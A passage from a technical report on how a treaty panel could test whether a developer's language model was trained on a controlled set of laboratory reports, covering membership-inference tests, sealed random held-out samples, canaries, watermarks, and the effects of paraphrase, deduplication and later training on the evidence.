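| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Could not generate realistic comparison documents from small datasets |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Could not separate used from unused text of the same kind |

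LLM dataset inference gave its clearest false alarms on MMLU and DROP, two benchmarks that the developer of OLMo 2 had not trained on. Each benchmark's creators had divided its questions into training and test sets, and Zarzecki and colleagues used the test questions as the comparison set. The method wrongly reported that all three sizes of OLMo 2 they tried had been trained on the training questions of both benchmarks. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty or style. If such differences within one benchmark can cause a false alarm, so can differences between reports from two laboratories. The method also failed to detect that all seven medical models had been trained on a set of medical exam questions.

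Post-hoc dataset inference uses generated comparison documents instead of searching for existing ones. A small model trains on part of the disputed collection and then generates new endings for passages from the rest. One classifier predicts from the text alone whether an ending is real or generated, and another also uses the accused model's scores. If the scores improve the predictions, this is treated as evidence of training. With 2,000 texts from each source, the generated endings were so easy to distinguish from the real ones that the text classifier reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from generators trained on almost all of each source, these AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. A collection of 10,000 reports lies between these two conditions, and the complainant would need a licence to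 train the generator on them.

CoDeC mainly detected familiarity with a type of text, as it had on the Pile. Zarzecki and colleagues think it is still useful for comparing many models on one dataset and identifying the unusual ones.

The 60% is not a general accuracy rate, because the researchers used default settings and often tested several sizes of one model on the same text. The types of error are more informative for a panel. A false alarm caused by mismatched documents could lead the panel to rule against an innocent developer, while the failures on small datasets would mostly lead it to miss real violations.

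### Checks that a panel can demand

The panel could require the complainant to run a blind classifier on the documents before anyone tests the model. Braun proposes that someone who sees only the text of a document should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Even an AUC of 0.53 would be a warning. The OLMo 2 scores that used no reference model had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.57, so a difference in wording could be about as large as the signal the experts sought. Passing the check would not prove that the sets matched, because a better classifier might find a subtler difference. The respondent's experts should therefore be free to build their own classifiers, under whatever security the reports require.

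A placebo test runs the entire procedure where training cannot have had any effect, for example on a model that its developer finished before the reports existed. A positive result then has to come from the documents. Banaei and colleagues found this problem in one group of their own papers. They had inserted text from the authors' source files, but the comparison papers were text extracted from PDFs. The twin had trained on neither group during that stage, yet its scores separated them with an AUC of 0.84. When they put both groups into the same format, the AUC fell to 0.48 for one format and 0.47 for the other, no better than guessing. A complainant could easily make the same mistake by comparing its own digital files with scanned reports from elsewhere.

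The placebo test should use at least as many documents as the real one, since a bias too small to detect in 100 pairs may determine the result in 10,000. If the placebo test fails, the complainant might offer to measure the bias and subtract it. Braun tried this with a test based on a model's internal activity and obtained a p-value of 0.0075. But the correction was itself an estimate, and once Braun allowed for its uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.0745. The panel would do better to ask the complainant for less biased comparison documents.

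The experts should also run the test on models that were not trained on the prohibited data. Anand did something similar for text completion, discarding any problem that models from other families also completed fairly well. This cut the share of problems flagged from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3 and from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of Olmo 3's flags had come from problems that were easy to complete. About half of Qwen2.5-7B's flags remained, which suggests that it had learned something the other models had not.

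The published papers could explain a high score on the disputed reports, so the innocent models need to have trained on those papers too. If no such model exists, a neutral laboratory could take a model trained on neither the papers nor the reports, train it further on the papers that the respondent says it used, and run the test again. If the reports then scored as high as they did on the respondent's model, the papers would be enough to explain the original result. The respondent would have to tell the laboratory which papers it used.

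## Sealed held-out samples as the comparison set

The complainant struggles to find comparison documents because it starts looking after the reports are in circulation. A treaty body that controlled the dataset could set some reports aside at random before anyone received a copy, and keep them sealed until a dispute arose. A developer could then have trained only on the released reports, and because the split was random, the two groups would not differ systematically in date, style or subject.

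The closest published proposal concerns benchmarks. Braun recommends that benchmark creators withhold a random fraction of the questions at release, because only random assignment makes the withheld and released questions exactly comparable. Maini and colleagues suggest using private drafts, which are not randomly chosen. No published scheme for controlled datasets appears to exist, so a treaty body would have to assemble one from parts that researchers developed for other purposes.

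### Splitting the dataset before release

Suppose the treaty body prepares the 10,000 reports before it licenses any copies. Its staff sort them into 5,000 pairs, matched for laboratory, date, subject and length. The test would be valid without close matching, but matching reduces noise. If two reports share text, such as the preliminary and final reports on one experiment, the staff combine them into a single document. Otherwise, training on a released report could also raise the score of a sealed one.

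The experts must test the same units that the staff drew. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, split one blogger's posts at random, took several passages from each post and ran dataset inference on posts that the model had not trained on. With five passages per post, the test gave a false alarm, with a p-value of 0.002. They attribute this false alarm to differences in topic between posts. But they had assigned whole posts at random, while the test counted each passage separately. Passages from one post resemble each other, so the test probably overstated the evidence. In a treaty dispute, the experts should calculate one score per report.

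Before the draw, the staff commit to the list of pairs by publishing, for each report, a hash of the text combined with a secret random string called a salt. The salt prevents outsiders from checking guesses about a report's contents. The staff then wait for a number from a randomness beacon, a network of independently run computers that publishes an unpredictable number every few seconds. They use a rule announced in advance to turn this number into a choice of which report to release from each pair. For example, they could hash the beacon's number together with the pair's number, then release the first report if the result is even and the second if it is odd.

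*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol that could handle much of this. It is meant for auditors who want to inspect a random sample of a private dataset. The owner signs the dataset's hashes and registers them with several independent servers. The beacon number published two rounds after the signing determines the sample. A server rejects hashes that arrive too late and signs a receipt for those it accepts. Backdating fails if at least one of the required servers is honest and the beacon is secure. The hashes for 10,000 reports would take up less than a megabyte. The protocol cannot show that the owner registered the whole dataset, so someone would still have to check the list against the laboratories' archives.

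### Why the false-positive rate is known

Zhang and colleagues, who argue that nobody can know the false-positive rate of an ordinary membership test on a commercial model, prove that a random draw solves the problem. Suppose a publisher picks a document x at random from a set X of candidates, releases it and keeps the others private. An expert later scores every candidate with the accused model, ranks them from most to least suspicious, and accuses the developer if x is among the top k. If every candidate was equally likely to be drawn, and the model did not depend on the draw, then

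false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of candidates. To prove this, take any finished model. At most k candidates can be in its top k, and the publisher was equally likely to release any of the |X| candidates. The chance that x is one of those k is therefore at most k/|X|. Since this holds for every model that training could have produced, it also holds on average over all of them.

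The proof holds for any score that the experts choose before they see the results. A poor score will miss real training, but it won't cause more false accusations. The bound also holds if the training run was odd. If the model happens to give one unseen candidate a very high score, the calculation already includes the chance of drawing that candidate.

The same argument covers pairs. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely ways to release one report from each of 20 pairs. Suppose the released report scores higher in 17 of the 20. The number of splits that would give a result of 17, 18, 19 or 20 is

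1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 1,351

and 1,351 / 1,048,576 is about 0.0013. This is called a sign test. A result of 17 is about what experts could expect with a nearly ideal reference model, since the included document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs in the OLMo 2 twin experiment.

With a weaker score, the experts would need more pairs, but they could now add them without magnifying a hidden bias. If the released report scored higher in only 55% of 5,000 pairs, the count would be 2,750, about seven standard deviations above the 2,500 expected by chance. The scores of related reports rise together, but this would not affect the calculation because the draw for each pair was independent. The developer could not attribute the result to published papers either, as long as the same papers would have appeared whichever reports the staff released.

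However, the guarantee holds only on average over possible random splits, and the treaty body splits the dataset only once. If that split happened to release the more predictable reports, it would count against every innocent developer tested with it. A placebo test on older models could reveal this problem.

### How the guarantee can fail

A leak of the sealed reports would help the respondent. If its developer had trained on all the released and sealed reports, both halves would score higher and the test would find no difference. If the developer had trained on all the released reports and half of the sealed ones, the average difference would be half as large, and the experts would need about four times as many pairs to detect it. Because a state whose spies copied the whole archive could pass the test, the treaty body should store the two halves in different places.

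Summaries and citations can make an innocent respondent look guilty, as in the Harry Potter example, because licensed scientists will discuss the released reports in articles and nobody can discuss the sealed ones. The treaty body could ask licensees to list their publications and drop the affected pairs, but this remedy is imperfect because scientists are more likely to cite striking reports. The remaining released reports would be less striking than their sealed partners, and no longer a random selection. Articles published before the draw do not bias the comparison, because they cannot depend on which reports are released. The body could therefore delay the draw until the laboratories had published their own findings.

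A complainant that ran the dataset itself could tamper with the split. It might secretly repeat the draw until it found a split in which an older model already predicted the released reports more easily. With 20 pairs and 1,000 draws, it would have a 72% chance of finding at least one split in which the released report was the more predictable one in 17 or more pairs. Models that resembled the older one would then fail the test even if they had never trained on the released reports. Karamuk and colleagues guard against repeated draws by having each server refuse a second registration under the same name, which works only if the parties agree on the name and the servers in advance. A complainant could also add a header to the released half alone, or change only that half's file format. The experts should therefore score both halves from the files that the staff hashed.

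The sealed half may also be usable for only one test. If the experts sent its reports through the developer's public service, the developer would have a copy and could train its next model on them. The treaty body could divide the 5,000 pairs into ten batches and open one for each dispute, although 500 pairs might not be enough if the developer had used only part of the dataset. Alternatively, the experts could run the test on the kind of isolated cluster that Shavit proposed, so that the reports never reach the developer and can be used again.

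### Custody of dangerous reports

Neither party to a dispute should hold the sealed half alone. A neutral custodian could keep it encrypted and divide the key among three organisations, any two of which could unlock it. They would unlock it only on the panel's order, after the respondent had deposited a hash of its model's weights and the complainant's experts had filed their score, threshold and number of pairs. Once the custodian opened the reports, the experts could check them against the published hashes. A missing report should count against the complainant, because a dishonest custodian could otherwise help the complainant by withholding unfavourable reports. Karamuk and colleagues have a similar rule, under which a selected item fails the audit if the owner does not produce it.

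The sealed half would be a store of hazardous biology. Someone would have to guard it for years, and nobody could use it for research. Thieves might find it more attractive than the scattered originals. The treaty body could reduce the risk by pairing only 1,000 reports and sealing 500, which would leave licensees with 95% of the dataset instead of half. It could also choose the pairs from the less dangerous reports. The draw within each pair would still be fair, but the test would miss a developer that had trained only on the most dangerous reports.

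This split does not work for data already in circulation. If copies of the 10,000 reports had spread before the treaty took effect, locking up half of them would not show which half a developer had obtained. The treaty body could still split new reports before adding them to the dataset.

### Canaries and traps

A treaty body that did not want to store dangerous reports could plant harmless random text, called a canary, in the reports it released. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After training, an expert compares the model's score for the real number with its scores for other numbers the publisher could have drawn. If the real number ranks first among 1,000 numbers, the p-value is at most 0.001. The other numbers don't need secure storage because anyone can generate them, and people who summarise an article are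 unlikely to repeat a meaningless number.

But a model rarely learns much about a random string from one exposure. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues tested repeated strings on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They could not detect strings that appeared 100 times in the training data. For long strings that appeared 1,000 times, the AUC was 0.75. Larger models may memorise such strings more easily. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia could detect random strings in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, if the strings occurred at least 90 times.

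Repetition makes traps vulnerable to deduplication, the routine removal of repeated text from training data. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) reports that varying the copies slightly is a partial remedy. When the researchers replaced four tokens across the copies, the AUC in a fine-tuned model fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Such traps might survive a filter that removes only exact repeats, but they would probably not survive rewriting, since a paraphrase of a report would normally omit meaningless text.

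The order of the documents can also serve as a canary. Braun describes a test by Oren and colleagues that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset in its published order than in shuffled orders. If the publisher chose the order at random, the test needs no comparison documents. But it detects only training on the dataset as a file, and would find nothing if the developer had shuffled the documents first.

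### Watermarked reports

A data watermark is a pattern spread through a document's wording. In one version, software randomly labels half the vocabulary "green" and slightly favours those words when it rewrites a text. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to produce green words. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have detected this tendency when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. The controlled dataset would be only about 0.001% of the data used in OLMo 2 1B's main training stage.

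Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, propose a watermark called SPECTRA for smaller collections. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each document. A second model that has not trained on the documents scores each paraphrase with Min-K%++, and the owner publishes one whose score is close to the original's. The owner later checks whether the published version's score has risen relative to the private original's under the accused model.

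To test this, they further trained a 410-million-parameter model on the watermarked documents and 5 billion tokens of ordinary text. The table gives the p-values for SPECTRA and for STAMP, an earlier method in which the owner publishes one watermarked rephrasing of each document and keeps several others private.

| Text | SPECTRA, trained on | SPECTRA, not trained on | STAMP, trained on | STAMP, not trained on |
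|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Wikipedia | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Hacker News (forum posts) | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.59 | 0.0007 | 0.15 |
| PeS2o (scientific papers) | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

With a threshold of 0.0001, SPECTRA made no mistakes. But three of its four p-values for unused text were below 0.05, which would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 tries if the tests were independent and valid. The paraphrases probably differed from the originals in ways that had nothing to do with training. The p-value of 0.02 for PubMed came from 500 documents, and the same bias in 5,000 documents would give an innocent developer a p-value below one in a billion. The models used for the "not trained on" results also lacked the 5 billion tokens of further training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the watermarked documents.

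A treaty body could correct this by producing several versions of each report and using the beacon to select which to release. The k/|X| guarantee would then apply. But the private versions would contain the same hazardous information as the released one, so they would need the same protection as a sealed half. Training on one version would also make the others more predictable, which would shrink the difference that the test measures. The laboratories might object to paraphrasing too, since a small change in wording can alter a technical instruction.

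### Generated comparison documents

If nobody split or marked the reports before release, the complainant can try to generate comparison documents with post-hoc dataset inference, described in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues, who developed the method, first asked GPT-4 for paraphrases, but a small classifier could distinguish these from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". They then fine-tuned a model to write new endings for passages of 64 tokens or fewer, and the AUC fell to 0.52. The method also compares two classifiers to correct for the remaining difference. Without that step, it gave a false positive with a p-value below 0.001.

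At a p-value threshold of 0.05, the full method correctly identified both text that a one-billion-parameter Pythia model had trained on and text it had not, for all 16 Pile sources tested. The paper states that every p-value for unused text was above 0.1, but its detailed results include four between 0.06 and 0.09, only slightly above the 0.05 threshold. These four would be false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used. Even 16 results without a false positive are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 17%.

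Zarzecki and colleagues tested the method on a small scale, with 2,000 documents per source. It missed all 16 cases of real training, and for all four models it wrongly flagged Hacker News posts that had not been used in training.

The 10,000 reports might provide enough text, since their 50 million tokens would yield about 780,000 passages of 64 tokens. But many of those passages would come from the same reports and repeat the same phrases, so they would provide less information than 780,000 independent passages. The complainant also could not rely on the k/|X| guarantee, because the real endings were not chosen at random.

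## Deduplication, paraphrase and other changes to the data

A random split gives the experts fair comparison documents, but the test can still fail if the developer trained on an altered version of the reports. Developers often alter text when preparing it for training, for example by removing repeats or converting files to plain text. A developer that wanted to hide a breach could also reword the reports. Any of these changes can lower the test scores while leaving most of the knowledge in the model.

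### Why the scores depend on exact wording

Most of the scores described so far are calculated from the probabilities the model gives to a document's exact tokens. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The freezer failed on Sunday", but the developer trained on "On Sunday the freezer broke down". The model can learn the same fact from either sentence, but training on the second raises the probability of "broke" after "freezer", not of "failed". An expert who scores the original sentence will therefore miss much of the training's effect.

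Ren and colleagues based their collection test on this dependence. They keep the first half of each text, paraphrase the second half, and measure how much less predictable the second half becomes. Predictability drops more for texts in the training data, probably because the original opening raises the probability the model assigns to the original continuation. When they paraphrased whole texts, including the opening, predictability dropped slightly on average.

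Some tests that need only text output also depend on wording. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one that compares a model's output with the document by surface similarity alone, so a continuation that expressed the same fact in different words would score low.

### Repeated copies and deduplication

The web contains many copies of popular texts, and a model retains a stronger trace of a text when it trains on several copies. Banaei and colleagues measured this by inserting some scientific papers into OLMo 2's training data more than once. The last column below gives the sample size needed for 80% power with the exact twin as the reference model, calculated from their results with the earlier formula.

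| Copies of each paper | Average effect (nats per token) | d | Papers caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed to test a collection at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% | 42 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% | 20 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% | 7 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% | 4 |

The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.7258 at 32 copies. Detection improved more slowly because the differences between papers also grew. From one copy to eight, the effect rose about sevenfold, but d, which accounts for those differences, rose less than fourfold. The percentages for repeated papers are rough because the samples were small, and the formula is unreliable for as few as four pairs.

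Deduplication would ruin most tests of a single document, but it would do much less damage to a test of the whole collection if the reference model is very close to the model being tested.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated sequences that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times more often, on average, than sequences that appeared once. They also found that existing methods for detecting memorised text were about as accurate as guessing on text without duplicates.

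A later result seems to contradict this. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) developed PETAL, a test that estimates token probabilities from a model's text output. They compared Pythia models trained on the Pile with versions trained on a deduplicated Pile. On code and forum posts, PETAL's AUC changed by no more than 0.01, and the AUCs of five other tests changed by no more than 0.03.

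The two findings are compatible if most of the test documents had no duplicates, because deduplication would not have changed how often the model saw them. Pythia's makers also trained both versions on the same number of tokens, so the models trained on the smaller, deduplicated Pile went through it about one and a half times, which would have offset some of the effect of deduplication. He and colleagues conclude that coarse deduplication is not enough to prevent memorisation, but their comparison provides little evidence about a document that had eight copies and lost seven.

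Lee and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that deduplication let them train models in fewer steps, with equal or better accuracy, and that these models emitted memorised text about ten times less often. A competent developer would therefore deduplicate its data whether or not it had used forbidden reports, so deduplication is not evidence of an attempt to hide anything. The complainant's experts should plan for the model having seen each report only once, even if they know that copies were on several websites.

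### What paraphrase does to the scores

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if an accused developer rewords its training text. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on documents from five sources, then repeated this with reworded documents. In a more drastic rewording, they also removed names, numbers and dates. They always ran the membership inference tests on the original wording, as an accuser would.

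The table shows AUCs after light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

| Documents and test | Original wording | Reworded | Reworded, without names, numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers, average of eight tests | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| arXiv papers, reference ratio | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| PubMed papers, average of eight tests | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
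| PubMed papers, reference ratio | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The reference ratio did much better than the other seven tests, so the averages understate how well the best test works. But even the reference ratio lost most of its ability to identify individual documents when their text was changed. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 20% of the arXiv papers in their original wording, 7.7% after rewording and 1.3% after the more drastic change.

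Rewording worked less well when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights, which leaves a stronger trace. AUCs were still 0.7 to 0.8 after rewording. Ertan and colleagues argue that even these AUCs are poor evidence, because rewording shifts the scores enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable. This is a good objection to a test of one document, but a weaker one to a collection test, which compares two groups of documents and does not need a threshold for each document.

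The evidence that the models stayed as useful is weaker. Ertan and colleagues had three other language models mark answers to 325 questions about each source. The average mark was 49.5 after training on the original text, 52.8 after rewording and 49.1 after the drastic version. But the model scored 47.8 before any fine-tuning, so even the original text raised the mark by only 1.7 points, and the test barely measured what the model had learned. For ordinary web pages, the drastic version removed the entire gain, and for forum posts it left the model worse than before fine-tuning. A laboratory report without its numbers would probably also lose much of what made it worth controlling.

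Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, found a steeper fall in AUC. When they fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on Wikipedia text, the loss score separated members from non-members perfectly (AUC 1.000). Its AUC fell to 0.539 when they trained on the same text rewritten in a very different style, and the reference ratio's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.603.

A perfect AUC means that the model had learned the original text far more thoroughly than a large model learns a document it sees once. Both experiments fine-tuned models on small collections, and Ertan and colleagues trained on theirs three times. Neither experiment shows how much signal would remain if a developer included reworded reports once among trillions of other tokens. The signal would be weaker in that case even without rewording, since scores that use no reference model have AUCs only slightly above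 0.5 on the original text.

### Tests that allow for rewording

An expert who suspects rewording could reword the test documents too. Li and colleagues propose a way to do this even if the expert doesn't know what the developer did. A second language model rewrites both the disputed and the comparison documents in various styles, and the expert looks for the style that best separates the two sets under the accused model. They report that this consistently restored the signal in Pythia, Llama 2 and Falcon models.

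Trying many styles and keeping the best raises the false-positive rate, so the expert would have to choose the style using one part of the documents and run the final test on another. A panel should also ask to see the whole procedure tried on models that were not trained on the documents.

In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the accused model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the candidate documents. They expect the model to do this more easily for text it has already learned. The best version of their method lost only a little accuracy when they used paraphrased documents. Its AUC fell from 0.784 to 0.745 on books, from 0.606 to 0.566 on Wikipedia pages and from 0.924 to 0.903 on arXiv papers.

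These results offer only limited reassurance. Yin and colleagues paraphrased the documents they tested, while the models had trained on the original wording. A developer hiding a breach would instead train on paraphrases of the prohibited documents. The unseen arXiv papers were also newer than the training papers, so the high AUC may partly reflect the difference in dates. The method requires access to the model's weights, or at least permission to train a copy.

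He and colleagues also paraphrased the documents they tested, and the AUCs of PETAL and five other tests changed by at most 0.01. They suggest that PETAL is robust because it measures meaning. A simpler explanation is that they used WikiMIA, the benchmark on which word counts alone reach an AUC of 0.99. A paraphrase of a page about an event in 2023 still describes an event in 2023, so paraphrasing would hardly affect a test that responds to dates.

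*SOFT* (2025) reports that testers who paraphrased their own documents did not recover the signal. However, Ertan and colleagues found errors in its published code and could not reproduce all of its results.

### Changes of format and language

A developer can unintentionally weaken the tests by using a different file format. For the papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted as source files, the effect on text extracted from PDFs was 0.35 times the effect on the source text (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.53). This estimate is exploratory and comes from 271 pairs.

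If the noise stayed the same, an effect 0.35 times as large would require about eight times as many pairs. With the exact twin, a test of scientific papers at the 5% level would need about 136 pairs instead of 17, or about 60 to 1,660 across the confidence interval. The complainant's experts can avoid much of this loss by finding out which versions of the reports were in circulation and scoring each of them, though they would have to allow for the extra tests.

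Translation changes every word, so it should weaken a test of the original text even more. The closest evidence comes from a study of benchmarks, *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Training models heavily on translated test questions raised their scores on the original questions, and existing detection methods missed it. No published experiment appears to have measured how much of the trace survives when a developer trains once on a translated report. The experts could translate the reports themselves and test the model on those translations, but their wording would differ from the developer's.

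### Whether pooling rescues the test

Averaging over many documents can recover a weak signal, provided that some signal remains. Take the average AUC of 0.54 for PubMed papers after the drastic rewording. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves with the same spread, this AUC means that their averages are 0.142 standard deviations apart. For two unpaired groups of independent documents, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the number needed in each group is

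2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.142² ≈ 613

The table repeats the calculation for the other PubMed results.

| Training text and test | AUC | Documents a side at the 5% level | At the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, average of eight tests | 0.66 | 37 | 91 |
| Reworded, average | 0.57 | 199 | 497 |
| Drastically reworded, average | 0.54 | 613 | 1,533 |
| Drastically reworded, reference ratio | 0.624 | 62 | 155 |

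The complainant has 10,000 reports, which is enough to meet even the requirement of 1,533 if the developer used them all. If the developer used a random tenth of them, the average test would need about 61,000 documents a side at the 5% level, far more than exist, and the reference ratio would need about 6,200. These figures also assume a trace as strong as the one left by three passes of fine-tuning. If the developer included the reports only once in its main training data, their use would be harder to detect.

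Well-matched comparison documents become more important as the signal shrinks. Ertan and colleagues ran a control that used only the words in the PubMed papers, without querying the model, and got an AUC of 0.528. The membership tests stayed close to 0.5 on the model before fine-tuning, so training probably caused most of the rise to 0.54. But if a difference in wording that large carried over into the test scores, a test with 613 documents in each group would flag an innocent developer about 54% of the time instead of 5%. A sealed sample held out at random would guard against this, because the developer cannot make a random split unfair by rewording the documents.

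Rewording makes a negative result less convincing. Suppose a collection test catches 80% of ordinary breaches at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 10% of breaches in which the developer reworded the reports. If the panel thinks that 30% of guilty developers would reword them, the test catches 59% of breaches overall. A negative result then lowers the probability of a breach from 50% to 29%, compared with 17% without rewording. Rewording weakens a positive result less, since the likelihood ratio falls from 80 to 59.

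### What evasion costs and what it leaves behind

Ertan and colleagues describe rewording as a realistic, low-cost step for an accused developer. At $10 per million tokens, a language model could rewrite all 50 million tokens of the controlled dataset for about $500, though checking the result would cost more. An error in one measurement could make a report useless, and a developer would need specialists to find such errors, who would then also know what the developer was doing.

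Altering the reports would leave traces that investigators might find, even though no test of the model can detect them. The developer would need a copy of the original reports, software to alter them, storage for the new versions, and people to run the process. If it used another company's language model, that company might have logs containing the reports. Such evidence can decide a case on its own. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), an American copyright case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

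Searching the training records for sentences from the reports would not find reworded copies. A search for similar meaning might, but it would also match published papers on the same experiments. Ertan and colleagues point out that a judge who cannot see the true training data cannot decide how much similarity is suspicious, and that the accused can leave documents out of its disclosure. The panel could instead ask where each suspicious document came from. A developer that had lawfully collected a journal article could usually name the journal, while a reworded report would have no obvious public source.

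Rewriting does not prove intent either, because developers also rewrite ordinary web pages to get cleaner training text. Rewriting the controlled reports but not similar public papers would be more suspicious. The treaty should state that training on a reworded or translated report counts as training on the original. Otherwise, a developer could admit to the rewriting and argue that it never trained on the controlled dataset.

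## Forgetting, data order and later training

A developer can weaken the evidence without altering the reports, because any later training changes the model's weights and gradually overwrites the trace that a report left.

### How later training overwrites a document

The training software scales each adjustment to the model's weights by a number called the learning rate. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of training so that the weights settle. The rate affects a document's trace in two ways, because it scales both the adjustment made for that document and the later adjustments that disturb it.

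A running average shows how the two effects can offset each other. Suppose a program reads 100 numbers one at a time and estimates their average. When it reads the nth number, it moves its estimate 1/n of the way towards that number. The tenth number therefore starts with a weight of 1/10. Each later step shrinks this weight, and the share left at the end is

(10/11) × (11/12) × … × (99/100) = 10%

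The fiftieth number starts with a weight of only 1/50 but keeps half of it, so it and the tenth number both end with a weight of 1/100. The tenth number lost 90% of its initial weight, but anyone who saw only the final weights would think that the program forgets nothing. If the program had moved its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new number, the last number would have a weight of 1/10 and the tenth would have almost none.

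### The OLMo 2 trajectories

Banaei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model. They scored their documents on checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates from both the model trained on the inserted documents and its twin. A document's advantage over its left-out partner stayed within 0.0011 nats per token of zero until the model trained on that document, then jumped before starting to fall.

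| When the model saw the document | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share kept at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 4,000 updates | 0.0843 | 21% | About 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | About 0.018 |

The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the stage's 23,852 updates, so earlier documents caused larger adjustments but were followed by more training. Across all documents, 68% of the peak effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

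An expert who tested only the final model would miss this decline. In that model, the effect was only about 0.0065 nats larger for a document seen at update 20,000 than for one seen at update 2,000, so the expert might wrongly conclude that the trace of a single exposure barely fades over 45 billion tokens of further training. If the respondent supplied checkpoints, the experts could look for the larger effect soon after exposure, which for early documents was almost five times as large as the final effect.

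The real losses were probably greater than these figures. The first checkpoint after a document came 495 updates late on average, so the researchers missed the true peak. They also could not fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of a document's position in the data. The learning rate fell roughly tenfold between the two groups in the table, but the peak fell only fourfold. The late readings may explain part of this difference, since early traces faded faster. With a different learning-rate schedule, early and late documents might not end up with equally strong traces.

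### Other experiments on forgetting

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had already measured this kind of forgetting in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*. They trained image, speech and language models on chosen examples, then continued training without them. They counted an example as forgotten once a given test could no longer detect it above a set success rate. In a speech model, phrases repeated 20 times became about 330 times harder to guess after 10,000 further updates. Language models with 110 million parameters forgot random strings within 10,000 updates, even strings they had seen 100 times.

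Repeated and unusual examples were forgotten more slowly, which might help a complainant whose reports contain unusual measurements. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through training an image model, examples seen just before the cut were forgotten more slowly than those seen just after.

Jagielski and colleagues also showed that forgetting depends on what the tester knows. A tester who had the exact training data and batch order could repeat the training with and without an example and compare the results. On a small image classifier, this method identified training examples with 97% accuracy even after 95 further passes through the data. The examples still affected the weights, but a tester without the training record could not distinguish their effect from the randomness of training.

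*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) later extended these findings to larger language models. The researchers inserted benchmark questions into the training of OLMo 7B, four times each, which raised the model's accuracy on those questions by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more updates on ordinary text, 87% of the gain had disappeared. In a model with 124 million parameters, even questions repeated 144 times eventually gave no advantage. This result required new text. When the researchers instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the advantage was gone.

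Part of the loss comes from weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. If γ is the learning rate at an update and λ is the strength of the decay, the share of an old adjustment that remains is

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₖλ)

over the k updates that follow. Bordt and colleagues calculate that this share falls to almost nothing for the first 40% of OLMo 7B's training and the first 10% of the training of Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. They conclude that these models have probably forgotten what they saw then. In their small-model experiments, forgetting was faster than the formula predicts. The OLMo 2 twin experiment agrees. With its published settings, weight decay alone would have left more than 90% of an adjustment made in the first 4,000 updates, but only 21% of the measured effect survived. Most of the loss must therefore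 have come from the new adjustments.

Findings differ on when in training a model is least likely to retain sensitive data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained six one-billion-parameter models with text inserted at different phases. They found that a model can forget text that does not keep appearing in training, and they recommend putting sensitive data early. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study by Leybzon and Kervadec that found more memorisation early and late in training than in the middle, which would make the middle the safest place for such data.

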